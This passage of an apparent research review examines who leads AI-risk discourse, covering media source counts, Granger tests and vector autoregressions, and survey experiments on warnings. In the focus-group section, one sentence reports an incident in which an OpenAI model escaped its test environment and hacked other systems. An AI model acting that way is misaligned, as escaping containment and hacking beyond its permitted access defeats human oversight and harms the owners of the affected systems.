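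The study's other main result is that ten people in each country received at least 70 percent of the mentions, while more than half of the researchers received none. Reporters told the study team that they go back to people who speak well and answer quickly. Some also admitted to reusing quotes from other outlets' articles or from press releases. A source count can therefore include the same interview several times, as if several reporters had independently sought out the expert.

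### Politicians and professors in Sweden

Most of these counts cover news articles, in which the reporter chooses whom to quote. Opinion articles are better evidence of who takes the initiative, because the writer usually decides to write. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were actually about AI. They proposed that an elite outside party politics was leading the debate while politicians stayed relatively quiet.

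Academics wrote 31 of the articles, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and people from non-governmental organisations 10. Academics and people from companies co-wrote the other four. The figures support the claim about academics. But politicians wrote almost as often as people from companies, so it would be misleading to say that business leads and politicians are silent on AI in general.

The differences are sharper for what Bruinsma and colleagues call long-term risk, meaning hypothetical scenarios and threats to humanity's existence. Of the eleven articles that made such a risk part of their core argument, academics wrote eight, academics and company authors together wrote two, and a company author wrote one. Politicians wrote none, and most of their articles made no argument about risk.

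Three weaknesses limit what one can conclude from this. The coders divided the articles among themselves, and apparently no two people classified the same one, so there is no measure of agreement. The published table is also inconsistent, listing 14 articles by politicians but classifying only 12 of them by risk. Finally, one mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of the eleven articles on long-term risk, so "an academic elite" may largely mean one professor and a few others. None of the computer scientists in the sample wrote about long-term risk.

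Opinion articles also provoke other opinion articles. On 18 February 2023 *Göteborgs-Posten* published one that accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it published "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems" (roughly translated), co-written by Moa Johansson, a member of the research team. (A different coder classified her articles.) The second article looks like a reply to the first or to the wider alarm, but each adds one to the academic or company total. The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, which probably prompted much of the writing regardless of who wrote it.

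Politicians' silence in the newspapers also does not mean that they were inactive. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that AI regulation was taking shape at the EU level. A minister negotiating the AI Act had little need to write for a Swedish newspaper.

### Articles about extinction

No one seems to have published a count of who gets quoted in articles about catastrophic or extinction risk. According to Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studies of AI news rarely focus on risk. They used a language model to sort the harms described in articles from six countries, but did not record who was quoted.

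Figures for AI news in general cannot stand in for figures on AI risk coverage, because much AI news is about products, and an article about a product nearly always includes the company that makes it. The mix of voices can change a lot with the subject. In the Swedish data, company authors wrote a fifth of all opinion articles but only one of the eleven on long-term risk, while academics' share rose from 42 to 73 percent. News articles about risk might instead feature companies more, since reporters have an obvious reason to quote an executive who says his own product could kill everyone.

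*Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025) comes closest to a sample of this kind. Horváthová collected 196 articles from 33 British newspapers that mentioned AI as an existential risk in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Most mentioned it only in passing. She read five closely and found that they tended to present the risk through a quote from an influential person, then move on to another subject. Horváthová says she opposes the focus on distant AI catastrophes. She also picked the five articles for their variety, so they don't show how often the person quoted was an executive.

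In one sample of British newspaper articles, academics featured prominently in coverage of existential risk from AI before executives did. Nerlich's blog post *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023) surveyed about 200 articles that combined AI with the phrase "existential risk". The first, from 2007, was about a television series whose guests included the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees and two others set up a research centre on such risks in Cambridge, and Rees dominated the coverage for some time. Musk appeared more often from 2015, and Hinton and Sam Altman became prominent only in 2023. A count of sources from 2023 alone could make Altman look like an originator of a debate that had been in the newspapers for 16 years. But "existential risk" is an academic term, which Bostrom defined in a 2002 article, so a search for it will tend to find academics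 and miss executives who gave similar warnings in other words.

### Access and origin

A high share of quotes shows that a group has access to reporters, but not that it raised the subject, because reporters routinely ask executives to respond to concerns that other people have raised. Suppose that two newspapers each publish ten articles on AI risk in a month, and that every article quotes one executive and one other person. A coder who records only speakers would judge the papers equally dependent on executives, even if executives' statements prompted most of the articles in one paper and few in the other. Also recording each article's news peg, the event that prompted it, would reveal this difference.

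| What prompted the article | Newspaper A | Newspaper B |
|---|---|---|
| An executive's warning or a company announcement | 8 | 1 |
| A minister's speech or a government report | 1 | 1 |
| A lawsuit by parents who say a chatbot harmed their child | 1 | 8 |

Executives mostly chose the subject in newspaper A, while parents did in newspaper B, where reporters then called the companies for a reply. Only newspaper A's coverage looks like elite-led discourse.

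Coding only who speaks in an article can also hide elite influence. One of Horváthová's five articles is a *Guardian* essay by the novelist Stephen Marche, who dismisses talk of extinction as a distraction. A source count would correctly record Marche as an independent critic, but he was responding in part to an open letter whose signatories included Musk. All five articles refer to something that executives, famous scientists or politicians had recently done, such as the open letter, Hinton's resignation from Google or a meeting between the prime minister and AI companies. These events may have prompted much of the British coverage in those months, but nobody has coded all 196 articles for the events that prompted them.

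Pegs are limited too, because they identify only the most recent event. If a rival company had paid for the parents' lawsuit, newspaper B's coverage would have originated with executives. If the executive's warning in newspaper A answered months of complaints from parents, newspaper A's coverage would have originated with the parents. To settle such cases, someone has to trace the claim back to whoever first made it.

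## Time-series studies of who moves first

Data on whom reporters quote doesn't show which group took up a subject first. To study that, researchers count how often each group mentions the subject per day or week, and check whether one group's counts, called an attention series, tend to rise before another's. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, did this for AI in the United States and concluded that the public leads Congress. If so, that would support discourse-led policy. But most of Schiff's evidence comes from groups that discussed AI in the same week, which can't show who moved first.

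### The Granger test

In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed a test of whether one series helps to forecast another. To ask whether public tweets about AI help to forecast tweets from Congress, a researcher would write this equation for week *t*:

*yₜ = a + b₁yₜ₋₁ + … + bₚyₜ₋ₚ + c₁xₜ₋₁ + … + cₚxₜ₋ₚ + eₜ*

Here *yₜ* is the number of tweets from Congress this week, *yₜ₋₁* is the number last week, and *xₜ₋₁* is the number of public tweets last week. The constant *a* sets the general level. The weights *b₁* to *bₚ* measure how strongly this week's count depends on Congress's tweets in the past *p* weeks, and *c₁* to *cₚ* measure what public tweets from those weeks add. The error *eₜ* is the part of this week's count that the equation does not forecast.

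The researcher fits the equation twice, first without the public tweets and then with them. *S₀* is the sum of the squared errors without them, *S₁* is the sum with them, and *n* is the number of weeks. The test statistic is

*F = [(S₀ − S₁) / p] ÷ [S₁ / (n − 2p − 1)]*

Suppose there are 100 weeks of data, the equation uses data from the previous two weeks, and adding public tweets reduces the sum of squared errors from 120 to 100. *F* is then 9.5. If public tweets were useless for forecasting, *F* would exceed about 3.1 only 5% of the time, so the researcher would conclude that the tweets improve the forecast.

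Researchers often say in such cases that *x* "Granger-causes" *y*, which is misleading because the test shows only whether *x* helps forecast *y*. Weather forecasts would easily pass the test, since yesterday's forecast predicts today's rain better than past rainfall alone does, even though forecasts don't cause rain.

### Vector autoregression

Congress may also influence the public, and the press may influence both. A vector autoregression (VAR) allows for these influences by giving each series its own equation, which includes the past values of all the series. With three groups and two weeks of past values, each equation has a constant and six weights, so the three equations have 21 numbers to estimate.

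Those numbers are hard to interpret one at a time because a rise in one series can pass through the others. Researchers therefore calculate impulse responses by adding an artificial jump to one series and using the equations to estimate how the others should change in later weeks. Suppose that a jump in public tweets adds 5 tweets from Congress a week later, and that 40 percent of any rise in Congress's tweets carries over to the following week. If the public's tweeting returns to normal immediately after the jump, Congress posts 5 extra tweets, then 2, then 0.8, for a cumulative response of 7.8 after three weeks.

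Two series may also jump in the same week, and researchers cannot tell from past values which moved the other. They usually rank the groups and assume that, within the week, each can affect only those below it. They have to choose the ranking themselves, and the results can depend heavily on it.

### Schiff's study of AI tweets

Schiff compared three series from January 2017 to December 2019: 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, which represented the public; 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress; and 5,773 *New York Times* articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence". Fewer than half of the 612 members who used Twitter ever posted about AI. Schiff used keyword lists to identify three frames: innovation (AI as a source of economic growth), ethics (social and ethical harms) and competition (rivalry with other countries, especially China).

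The first set of models compares two groups at a time within the same week. The table gives the percentage change in one group's output when another group's output was one standard deviation higher, roughly a typical swing. The figure in brackets is the p-value, the probability of finding a link at least that strong if none existed.

| Higher output from | Change in | All AI | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
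|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Congress | 22.4% (0.003) | 20.2% (0.015) | 13.1% (0.149) | 3.7% (0.733) |
| Congress | Public | 2.4% (0.002) | 1.7% (0.042) | 2.8% (0.161) | 1.4% (0.694) |
| *Times* | Congress | 13.1% (0.024) | 18.0% (0.012) | 13.6% (0.079) | 3.7% (0.736) |
| Congress | *Times* | 8.5% (0.01) | 9.0% (0.003) | 6.1% (0.119) | 1.2% (0.74) |

The effects are small in absolute terms. The 22.4 percent rise is about one and a half extra tweets a week from all of Congress. The percentage may also be too high, because Schiff calculated it from an average of 6.66 tweets a week, but 1,477 tweets over three years average about 9.4 a week. Using that average, the rise would be 16 percent. The *Times* figures have the same problem, and Schiff does not explain the difference.

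Schiff then ran a vector autoregression on the attention of the public, Congress and the *Times*, with two weekly lags. A jump in public attention raised later attention in Congress, with no clear effect in the other direction. The public accounted for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI and the *Times* for 4 to 5 percent, though the estimated effect of the *Times* was too uncertain to rule out zero. When Schiff repeated the analysis for each frame, the public influenced Congress's attention to innovation but had no detectable influence on its attention to ethics or competition.

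### Same-week links and the direction of influence

The gap between 22.4 and 2.4 percent is very little evidence that influence runs from the public to Congress rather than the other way. A same-week comparison of two series contains only one association, and Schiff's method expresses it first as a percentage of Congress's average and then as a percentage of the public's. Schiff nevertheless cites the gap as a reason to think that outside factors play little part in the link.

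Suppose the two series have a correlation of 0.25, and that Congress's weekly count typically varies by 90 percent of its average and the public's by 10 percent. Congress's handful of tweets a week fluctuates far more, relative to its size, than the public's 31,000. A typical rise in public attention will then go with 22.5 percent more tweets from Congress (0.25 × 90), and a typical rise in Congress's attention with 2.5 percent more from the public (0.25 × 10), even though neither group leads. The p-values support this reading because they are nearly the same in both directions for each pair of groups. They would be identical in a plain regression, but differ a little here because Schiff also adjusted for trends and momentum.

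Schiff looked for evidence of who moved first. When the models used only attention from one, two or three weeks earlier, the effects shrank and were no longer statistically significant. Granger tests also pointed to links within the same week rather than across weeks.

The VAR seems to contradict this, but its impulse responses include same-week movements, which depend on how the researcher ranks the groups. Schiff does not report the ranking. If the public came first, the method would have attributed any same-week movement the public shared with Congress to the public, and ruled out any influence of Congress on the public within the week. That would tend to produce the pattern Schiff found. Rerunning the model with Congress first would show how much of the result depends on the ranking.

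A further check, on individual members of Congress, gives inconsistent results. Schiff estimates that higher public attention produced 1.10 extra tweets a week across all members, but 6.23 from the 306 members who used Twitter most. For both figures to be right, the remaining members would have had to post about five fewer tweets a week between them, which is hardly possible when Congress as a whole averaged fewer than ten.

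The study suggests only that members of Congress posted more about AI in weeks when Twitter users or the *Times* wrote more about it. Schiff warns that the same-week results "cannot safely be interpreted causally", and incidents or other news could explain them. But Twitter users' posts and *Times* articles showed no clear link to each other, so a single kind of event probably did not prompt all three groups to write about AI.

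### Ethics and the #AI public

Schiff's finding of no link on ethics is the result closest to the extinction debate, since the ethics keywords include "threat", "fear" and "humanity". That result is uncertain because the estimate for ethics, 13.1 percent, is not far below the 20.2 percent for innovation, and Congress posted only two or three tweets a week about ethics, too few to detect a moderate effect reliably. The competition estimate is close to zero, but it is based on even fewer tweets.

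The longer trend is more informative. Ethics went from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half of them in three years, while its share of public tweets rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Most of Schiff's models use week-to-week changes, which largely leaves out this growth. The volume of tweets from #AI users probably did not draw Congress to the ethics of AI. Experts, staff, reporters or incidents may have. The *Times* was already using ethical terms in about 70 percent of its AI articles at the start of the period, and in more than 90 percent by the end.

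Schiff's definition of the public is a bigger problem. Schiff meant the public to be individuals with a strong interest in AI, but describes no step that removed companies, researchers, news outlets or users outside the United States, so a firm that advertised its software with #AI would count as part of the public. The keywords for innovation include "startup", "boost" and "disrupt", which are common in marketing, and the tweets used this frame nearly four times as often as the ethics frame. Schiff concludes that Congress follows the public only on innovation, but this result might partly reflect legislators and technology companies talking about the industry in the same weeks, in which case the study labelled elite-led discourse as public attention.

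The data also end before ChatGPT and more than three years before the extinction statement. No one seems to have repeated the analysis for the years since. A conference paper from April 2026, *Who sets the AI Agenda?*, covers how the president and Congress discuss AI governance. It uses topic modelling, in which software groups words that tend to occur together, to identify themes in speeches and congressional records. Finding out who moved first would also require dating each theme in both sets of records, and finding out whether either followed the public would require a third series with data on the public.

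### Which publics lead Congress

Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads?*, avoided two of these problems by counting days instead of weeks and by separating several groups of citizens. They collected tweets from members of Congress in 2013 and 2014, along with those of 36 large media outlets and four samples of Twitter users:

- About 25,000 randomly chosen American users represented the general public.
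- An attentive public consisted of 10,000 users who followed at least one of five major news outlets.
- Republican and Democratic supporters, 10,000 of each, followed at least three members of Congress from one party and none from the other.

Barberá and colleagues used a topic model to identify 46 political issues in the tweets, none of which was AI. They then fitted a VAR with seven daily lags. To compare the groups, they calculated what would happen over 15 days if one group gave an issue 10 percentage points more of its attention for a single day.

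Legislators responded most to their own party's supporters, with a cumulative rise in attention of about 3 points. The rise was about 2.25 points for Democrats in Congress and 1.75 for Republicans after the same change among the attentive public, and about 2 and 1.5 points after a change among the general public. Influence in the other direction was weaker. For example, Republican supporters responded by only 1.25 points when Republicans in Congress changed their attention.

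These figures are better evidence than Schiff's of who moves first because they relate attention on one day to attention on later days. But as Barberá and colleagues acknowledge, comparing equal 10-point changes exaggerates the public's influence, since politicians devote more of their tweets to politics and shift their attention by that much more often. The general public rarely makes such a large shift, which is the main reason to regard it as a weak leader. For Democrats, its estimated effect per point was almost as large as the attentive public's.

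The order may also partly reflect how quickly each group can post. The 46 issues include Ebola and the Malaysia Airlines crash in Ukraine. A citizen can tweet about a crash within minutes, while a legislator's office may need a day to approve a statement, so citizens would come first even if neither group paid attention to the other. Other issues were hashtag campaigns, such as #MiddleClassFirst. If party staff organised a campaign and supporters posted before legislators did, the VAR would show supporters leading a debate that party elites had planned. Barberá and colleagues say that their method cannot rule out unobserved influences of this kind.

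The media outlets led more than they followed. A change in their attention predicted a larger later change in each other group's attention than a change in that group's attention predicted in theirs. The outlets also followed party supporters more closely than they followed members of Congress. This fits somewhat poorly with indexing theory but doesn't directly contradict it, because indexing mainly concerns the range of opinion on a subject, and Barberá and colleagues measured only how much attention the subject received.

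Which outlets researchers count also matters. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Intermedia Agenda Setting during the 2016 and 2020 U.S. Presidential Elections*, compared headlines about the candidates from hundreds of news sites. High-credibility sites led on more topics, and for longer, than low-credibility ones. A time series of *Times* coverage may therefore show reasonably well when a subject entered the established press, but it could miss a debate that began elsewhere.

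If the results of Barberá and colleagues carry over to AI, legislators would respond mainly to committed supporters, and policy that follows public discussion would come from a small, unrepresentative part of the public. The #AI users in Schiff's study are more like an attentive public than the general public. Neither study has a separate series for company executives, so neither can test whether executives start debates that committed citizens then take up.

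### Crime and drugs

The best-known evidence that officials move first comes from American debate about crime. *Setting the Public Agenda* (Beckett, 1994) studied public concern about street crime between 1964 and 1974, and about drug use. It used regression to compare opinion polls with official crime figures, a national survey of drug use, and measures of government and media activity on both. Shifts in public concern were associated with earlier government initiatives and, to some extent, media initiatives, but were not explained by the reported amount of crime or drug use.

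Critics suspect the same reverse causation in AI policy. Beckett had crime figures as an independent measure of how bad the problem was, but there is no comparable weekly measure of the risk that AI will escape human control.

Later research has made the crime case less clear. Much of this work measures concern with a Gallup question that asks people to name the country's most important problem. Cheliotis (2019), in *Neither dupes, nor pipers*, compiled 103 of these polls from 1960 to 1980 and found that an average of only 1 percent of respondents named crime in 1960–65 and 3.6 percent in 1965–80. The only clear spike came in 1968, when Gallup greatly exaggerated the level of concern in two polls by merging "crime" with "lawlessness". Cheliotis suspects that the resulting press coverage added to the alarm in later polls, which would mean that the polling itself helped to raise public concern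 about crime.

Cheliotis also points out that Beckett's 1997 book used only the last Gallup poll in each year. This is a serious weakness in a study of who moved first. If officials launched an initiative in March and the poll was in November, the initiative would appear to come first even if people had been worried since January.

Even the crime figures partly depend on policy. Violent crime rose by 43 percent between 1973 and 1980 in police records, but by less than 2 percent in a national survey of victims. In the late 1960s, local police had a reason to report more crime because funding depended on need. A researcher who uses police records to measure actual crime may therefore also be measuring an effect of government policy.

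Other research suggests that the public led. In *The Public's Increasing Punitiveness and Its Influence on Mass Incarceration* (2014), Enns built a measure of public support for being tough on crime and argued that growing support was a primary reason for the rise in imprisonment. In *Incarceration Nation* (2016), Enns added that presidential rhetoric and congressional hearings followed changes in this measure.

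Beckett and Enns may both be right, because they measured different things. People can want longer prison sentences for years without thinking crime is the country's most important problem. Officials could have followed the public's preferences on punishment while also drawing more public attention to crime. A study of AI would likewise need to separate how worried people are from what they want governments to do.

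Richard Nixon's 1968 presidential campaign shows why evidence about who moved first can be hard to interpret. Enns cites internal memos suggesting that Nixon stressed crime in response to concern in the polls. Cheliotis (2026), in *Manufacturing concern*, argues from archival sources that Nixon's "law and order" message was meant to manipulate the public. A campaign can do both, by polling people to learn what they fear and then trying to make them more afraid. In the data, public concern would come first, then the campaign, then more concern.

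### An invented bill

A Granger test can go wrong when the policy decision is private. Suppose that in week 0 ministers privately decide to introduce an AI bill and commission a report on AI risk. The report comes out in week 20 and fills the news for three weeks. The bill appears in week 24, and ministers talk about it for three weeks. For simplicity, assume the bill itself attracts no extra articles.

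| Week | Event | All articles on AI | Articles not about the report | Ministers' statements on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Private decision | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 1–19 | Drafting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 20 | Report published | 60 | 10 | 2 |
| 21 | | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| 22 | | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 23 | | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 24 | Bill published | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 25 | | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 26 | | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 27–51 | | 10 | 10 | 2 |

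A researcher who has only the articles and the statements first tries to forecast each week's statements from those of the previous four weeks. This helps little in week 24, because the four weeks before it were ordinary. The squared errors for the year add up to about 98, nearly all of it from that one week. When the researcher adds the articles to the forecast, the errors fall to zero, because the number of statements each week is exactly one fifth of the number of articles four weeks earlier. The ministers had made their decision 20 weeks before the first article about the report, yet this result, the strongest a Granger test can give, would naturally be read as showing that every five articles produced one statement a month later.

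Suppose the researcher obtains the minutes of the private meeting and adds the decision date to the equation, with an effect 24 to 26 weeks later. The decision now forecasts the statements perfectly and the articles add nothing, although the articles also forecast the statements perfectly when the decision is left out. With a single bill, adding the date just marks three weeks as different from the rest, so the test can no longer attribute the statements to the articles, but it can't rule out their influence either.

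More cases would separate the two explanations. In a hypothetical second case, the report is delayed until after the bill appears, but the bill still appears 24 weeks after the decision. In a hypothetical third, an outside group's report attracts just as many articles as the first report, but ministers have made no decision and no bill follows. Across all three cases, the decision date forecasts the statements, and the articles do not improve the forecast. If the second bill had stalled without the publicity, or the outside report had led to a bill, the researcher would have good evidence that debate mattered.

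The other approach is to remove the articles about the commissioned report. That leaves 10 articles every week, and a constant series can't improve a forecast, so the errors stay at 98 and the apparent influence of the press disappears. But this approach can also remove real outside debate. If critics outside government responded to the report and persuaded ministers to change the bill, their articles were part of that debate, even though an official report prompted them. It would be better to remove only articles that repeat the report and keep those that bring in new arguments or opponents.

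The minutes could also show whether the debate changed the timing. If ministers had always planned to publish in week 24, the coverage made no difference to the date. If they had planned on week 40, the coverage may have brought the bill forward by 16 weeks. In that case the policy's timing would be discourse-led, even though ministers had already chosen the policy. The researcher needs both the original timetable and the decision date, which contracts or drafting instructions sometimes record.

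### Weekly counts, anticipation and private contact

Schiff counted by week because Congress tweeted about AI too rarely for daily counts and members tended to post on particular days. But weekly counts hide the order of posts within a week. If a senator posts about AI on Monday, thousands of people respond on Tuesday and ten of the senator's colleagues join in on Thursday, all of those posts are counted in the same week. If the same exchange starts on a Saturday, Congress appears to lead by a week, even though the influence is the same.

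Daily counts are better for studying exchanges on social media, but they do not help with slow decisions. Barberá and colleagues looked back seven days, which is too short to connect a bill with a decision 24 weeks earlier. Looking back half a year would require estimating many weights from few AI laws. Records of decisions are more useful for studying slow decisions than more frequent counts of tweets.

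Even perfect daily data can show the wrong order when people react to an event before it happens. If a congressional committee announces an AI hearing ten days in advance, companies and campaigners might post about it in the week before, and members of Congress on the day. A Granger test would then suggest that the companies and campaigners led Congress, although they were reacting to its plans. Similarly, the 2023 extinction statement came out just as American and European politicians were meeting and were expected to discuss AI regulation, so articles about the statement could have preceded the politicians' remarks without causing them.

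If a minister announces a law early because newspapers are about to demand one, policy comes first in the data even though expected coverage prompted the announcement. Researchers can partly correct for this by dating a hearing or bill from its announcement or first leak, but they can't date expectations that nobody wrote down.

No attention series covers what people say in private. A company might brief a senator in March and a reporter in April, and the senator might give a speech in May. The public record would then show an article followed by a speech, and a Granger test would suggest that the article led to the speech. Researchers can reduce the risk that something else moved both series by adding the dates of incidents, using lobbying records, or finding natural experiments in which unrelated news displaced AI coverage. But lobbying records rarely reveal what was said. If some of the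 people who told Axios in November 2026 about fears inside OpenAI and Anthropic had already spoken to senators, a daily series would still show Axios moving first.

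## Experiments on whether leaders' warnings move the public

Leaders can manufacture public demand only if their words change what citizens think or do, however much news coverage those words get. Data on attention over time can't show whether a speech changed anyone's mind, because the people who heard it also saw the news that prompted it. Experiments can test the effect directly. The results so far suggest that a warning about AI can change people's survey answers, at least for a while. There is much less evidence that it makes them act, or that it matters who gives the warning.

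### Random assignment

In the simplest experiment, a computer randomly picks half of the participants to read a warning, and then everyone answers the same question. People who already worry about AI are equally likely to end up in either half, so if the halves differ by more than chance would produce, the warning caused the difference. Suppose 1,000 people take part, and 70 percent of those who read a chief executive's warning want an AI law, compared with 64 percent of the rest. The estimated effect is 6 percentage points, but with so few people the true effect could be from about 0 to 12. With 10,000 people, the range would shrink to about 4 to 8.

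An elite cue is a signal from a prominent person or party that citizens use to form an opinion. To measure its effect, researchers have to give participants the same words under different names. An experiment that attributed a warning only to an executive would not isolate the executive's influence, because the argument might have persuaded people whoever made it.

These experiments cannot show who started a real debate, because the researcher introduces the warning. If participants respond to a warning from Sam Altman, that suggests he could have influenced opinion in 2023, but he may only have been repeating what others were already saying. Participants also have to read a text that many would otherwise have skipped, which exaggerates its effect. But people in the control group have been hearing about AI for years, so an experiment in 2026 measures the effect of one more warning. A small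 effect might mean that earlier warnings had already persuaded most of those open to persuasion.

Harvard Magazine describes an experiment on real news, in which the political scientist Gary King and his team arranged for news outlets to write about a chosen policy area one week and not the next. Twitter discussion of the subject rose by 62.7 percent in the week the stories ran, and when an outlet expressed an opinion, public opinion moved 2.3 percent towards it. The two percentages measure different things, but they suggest that news coverage can get people talking without changing many minds. Leaders who get into the news might likewise start a debate without creating much public demand for action.

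### The messenger

In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) ran an experiment within a representative survey of Americans. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. They randomly varied both what a message about AI said and who delivered it. The messages covered racial bias in decisions made with AI, job automation, and the social effects of large language models. They then measured support for regulating AI with attitude questions and "quasi-behavioral" measures.

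Their abstract gives no results, and Mitts (2025) still listed the study as a working paper in a July 2025 CV. A Columbia Data Science Institute profile of Raviv reports that information from trusted, nonpartisan sources can significantly shift public views on AI. But the profile sums up several of Raviv's projects, so we can't tell how much of this finding comes from the experiment with Mitts. The finding also may not apply to senators or executives, since many citizens would not regard a senator as nonpartisan or trust an executive with a product to sell. The experiment left out extinction and loss of control, so it could show the effect of elite cues on AI in general but not of the best-known warnings.

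Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report results from a similar experiment on AI and the environment in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups read a message from either a scientist or a journalist, saying either that AI saves energy or that it uses a great deal of it. The fifth group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The group that read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The negative message lowered the rating by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from a journalist. The positive message raised it by 20.4 and 20.7 points, respectively.

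The messenger made a clear difference to only one of the many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled refrigerators, and with so many outcomes that result could easily be chance. But the study was a weak test of elite cues, because the journalists were reporting scientists' findings, so both versions drew on scientific authority, and neither came from a politician or an executive.

Policy views changed much less than beliefs did. The negative messages raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points, less than a fifth of their effect on beliefs about the environment. So a leader who convinces people that AI is harmful may still gain little extra support for a law.

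Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closer to testing real executives. In July and August 2026, focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women turned dials to record their reactions as they listened to a script. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed catastrophic risk as fearmongering.

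This result is only suggestive, because Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random and changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, the new version admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction. If the result holds more widely, incidents persuade people better than executives do, and it would be a mistake to credit executives with the whole rise in public concern after an incident they also talk about.

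Participants in the first round also supported all six safety policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. This suggests people can want AI regulation without believing the executives' most extreme warnings.

### Survey answers and petitions

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested a politician's warning on a much larger scale. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician who predicted that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and who promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one, or none.

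Of those who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the share who gave job losses as a reason by 12.1 points, so some people who would have wanted intervention anyway seem to have adopted the politician's argument for it. Support for constraints on big technology companies, redistribution and education rose slightly after all three statements, even the optimistic one, so the pessimistic statement did not build support for any particular programme.

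Participants could then choose a petition on the website Change.org. About 45 percent of those who had read no statement were willing to sign one. The pessimistic statement changed this by less than one percentage point, well within chance, while the optimistic and balanced statements lowered it by 3.0 and 3.5 points. Only around 3 percent of the whole sample went on to sign. The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is therefore misleading about warnings, which had no clear effect on willingness to sign. If public demand means both what citizens want and what they would act on, this warning changed what they wanted but not their willingness to act.

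About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect on policy views. If the four groups were still about equal in size, each had roughly 750 people, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect of the original size but not one of half that size. So the effect probably shrank but may not have disappeared. Real politicians also repeat themselves, and the effect of a campaign might last longer than that of a single statement.

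The experiment has two other limits as a test of elite cues. Nobody read the same text without the politician, so we can't tell whether people responded to the speaker or the argument. The politician also had no party, and voters often rely on party to decide whom to believe.

The 64 percent may be the most important figure in the paper. Battiston and colleagues found that most people already wanted politicians to act on AI, although the main parties and their leaders had hardly mentioned it in their election programmes or Facebook posts. Party leaders can't have created that demand by campaigning on AI. Executives, scientists, news coverage or people's own experience at work might have.

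Warnings of catastrophe can change survey answers too. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, and found little or no effect. They also gave 97 of their 815 American participants a "Doomsday" packet, with excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms, to check that reading could shift opinion at all. These participants' views changed substantially. They answered the questions right after reading, so the result doesn't show how long the change lasts.

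*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Hoes and Gilardi that stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about the harm AI is already doing. Critics sometimes suspect that executives talk about extinction to distract people from current harm, and this finding is evidence against the idea that the public is easy to distract. Legislators might still be distracted, because they have time for only a few bills.

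Some studies report larger effects but have no control group. *Paper Summary*, a forum post on the effectiveness of warnings about existential risk, describes ten surveys of 50 Americans or Dutch people, each built around a different article or video. The videos included warnings by Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Awareness of the risk rose among 26 to 64 percent of participants, depending on the survey. These shares overstate the effect, because some people will give a higher answer the second time by chance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that among people who attended a talk at Harvard, the median estimate of existential risk if AI development continues unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 percent. This audience is unlikely to resemble the general public, since its median estimate was already 50 percent before the talk.

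### Extinction compared with other worries

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction is a poor subject for mobilising the public. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would most motivate them to sign a petition, write to a politician or do something similar. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

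The themes of jobs and children scored highest, and existential risk scored lowest overall. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues worry about existential risk and write that early warnings moved them to act. They therefore had no obvious wish for the theme to score badly, though they favour campaigns about everyday harms.

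The method ranks messages but does not measure whether any of them changes minds. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 10 people in 100 to sign a petition, and a message about extinction would persuade 6. The extinction message would rank lower even though it worked. If neither message persuaded anyone, the ranking could look the same. The results therefore do not contradict Hou and colleagues, whose participants changed their views after reading about catastrophe, but they suggest that a leader who wanted to create demand for AI laws would do better to talk about jobs or children.

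Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that the 2023 extinction statement won attention without creating lasting public interest in regulation. They cite worldwide Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released the statement, but stayed low overall. The Bletchley Park summit that November, which Rishi Sunak had announced as a response to such risks, had little effect. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches for "AI suicide" after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California.

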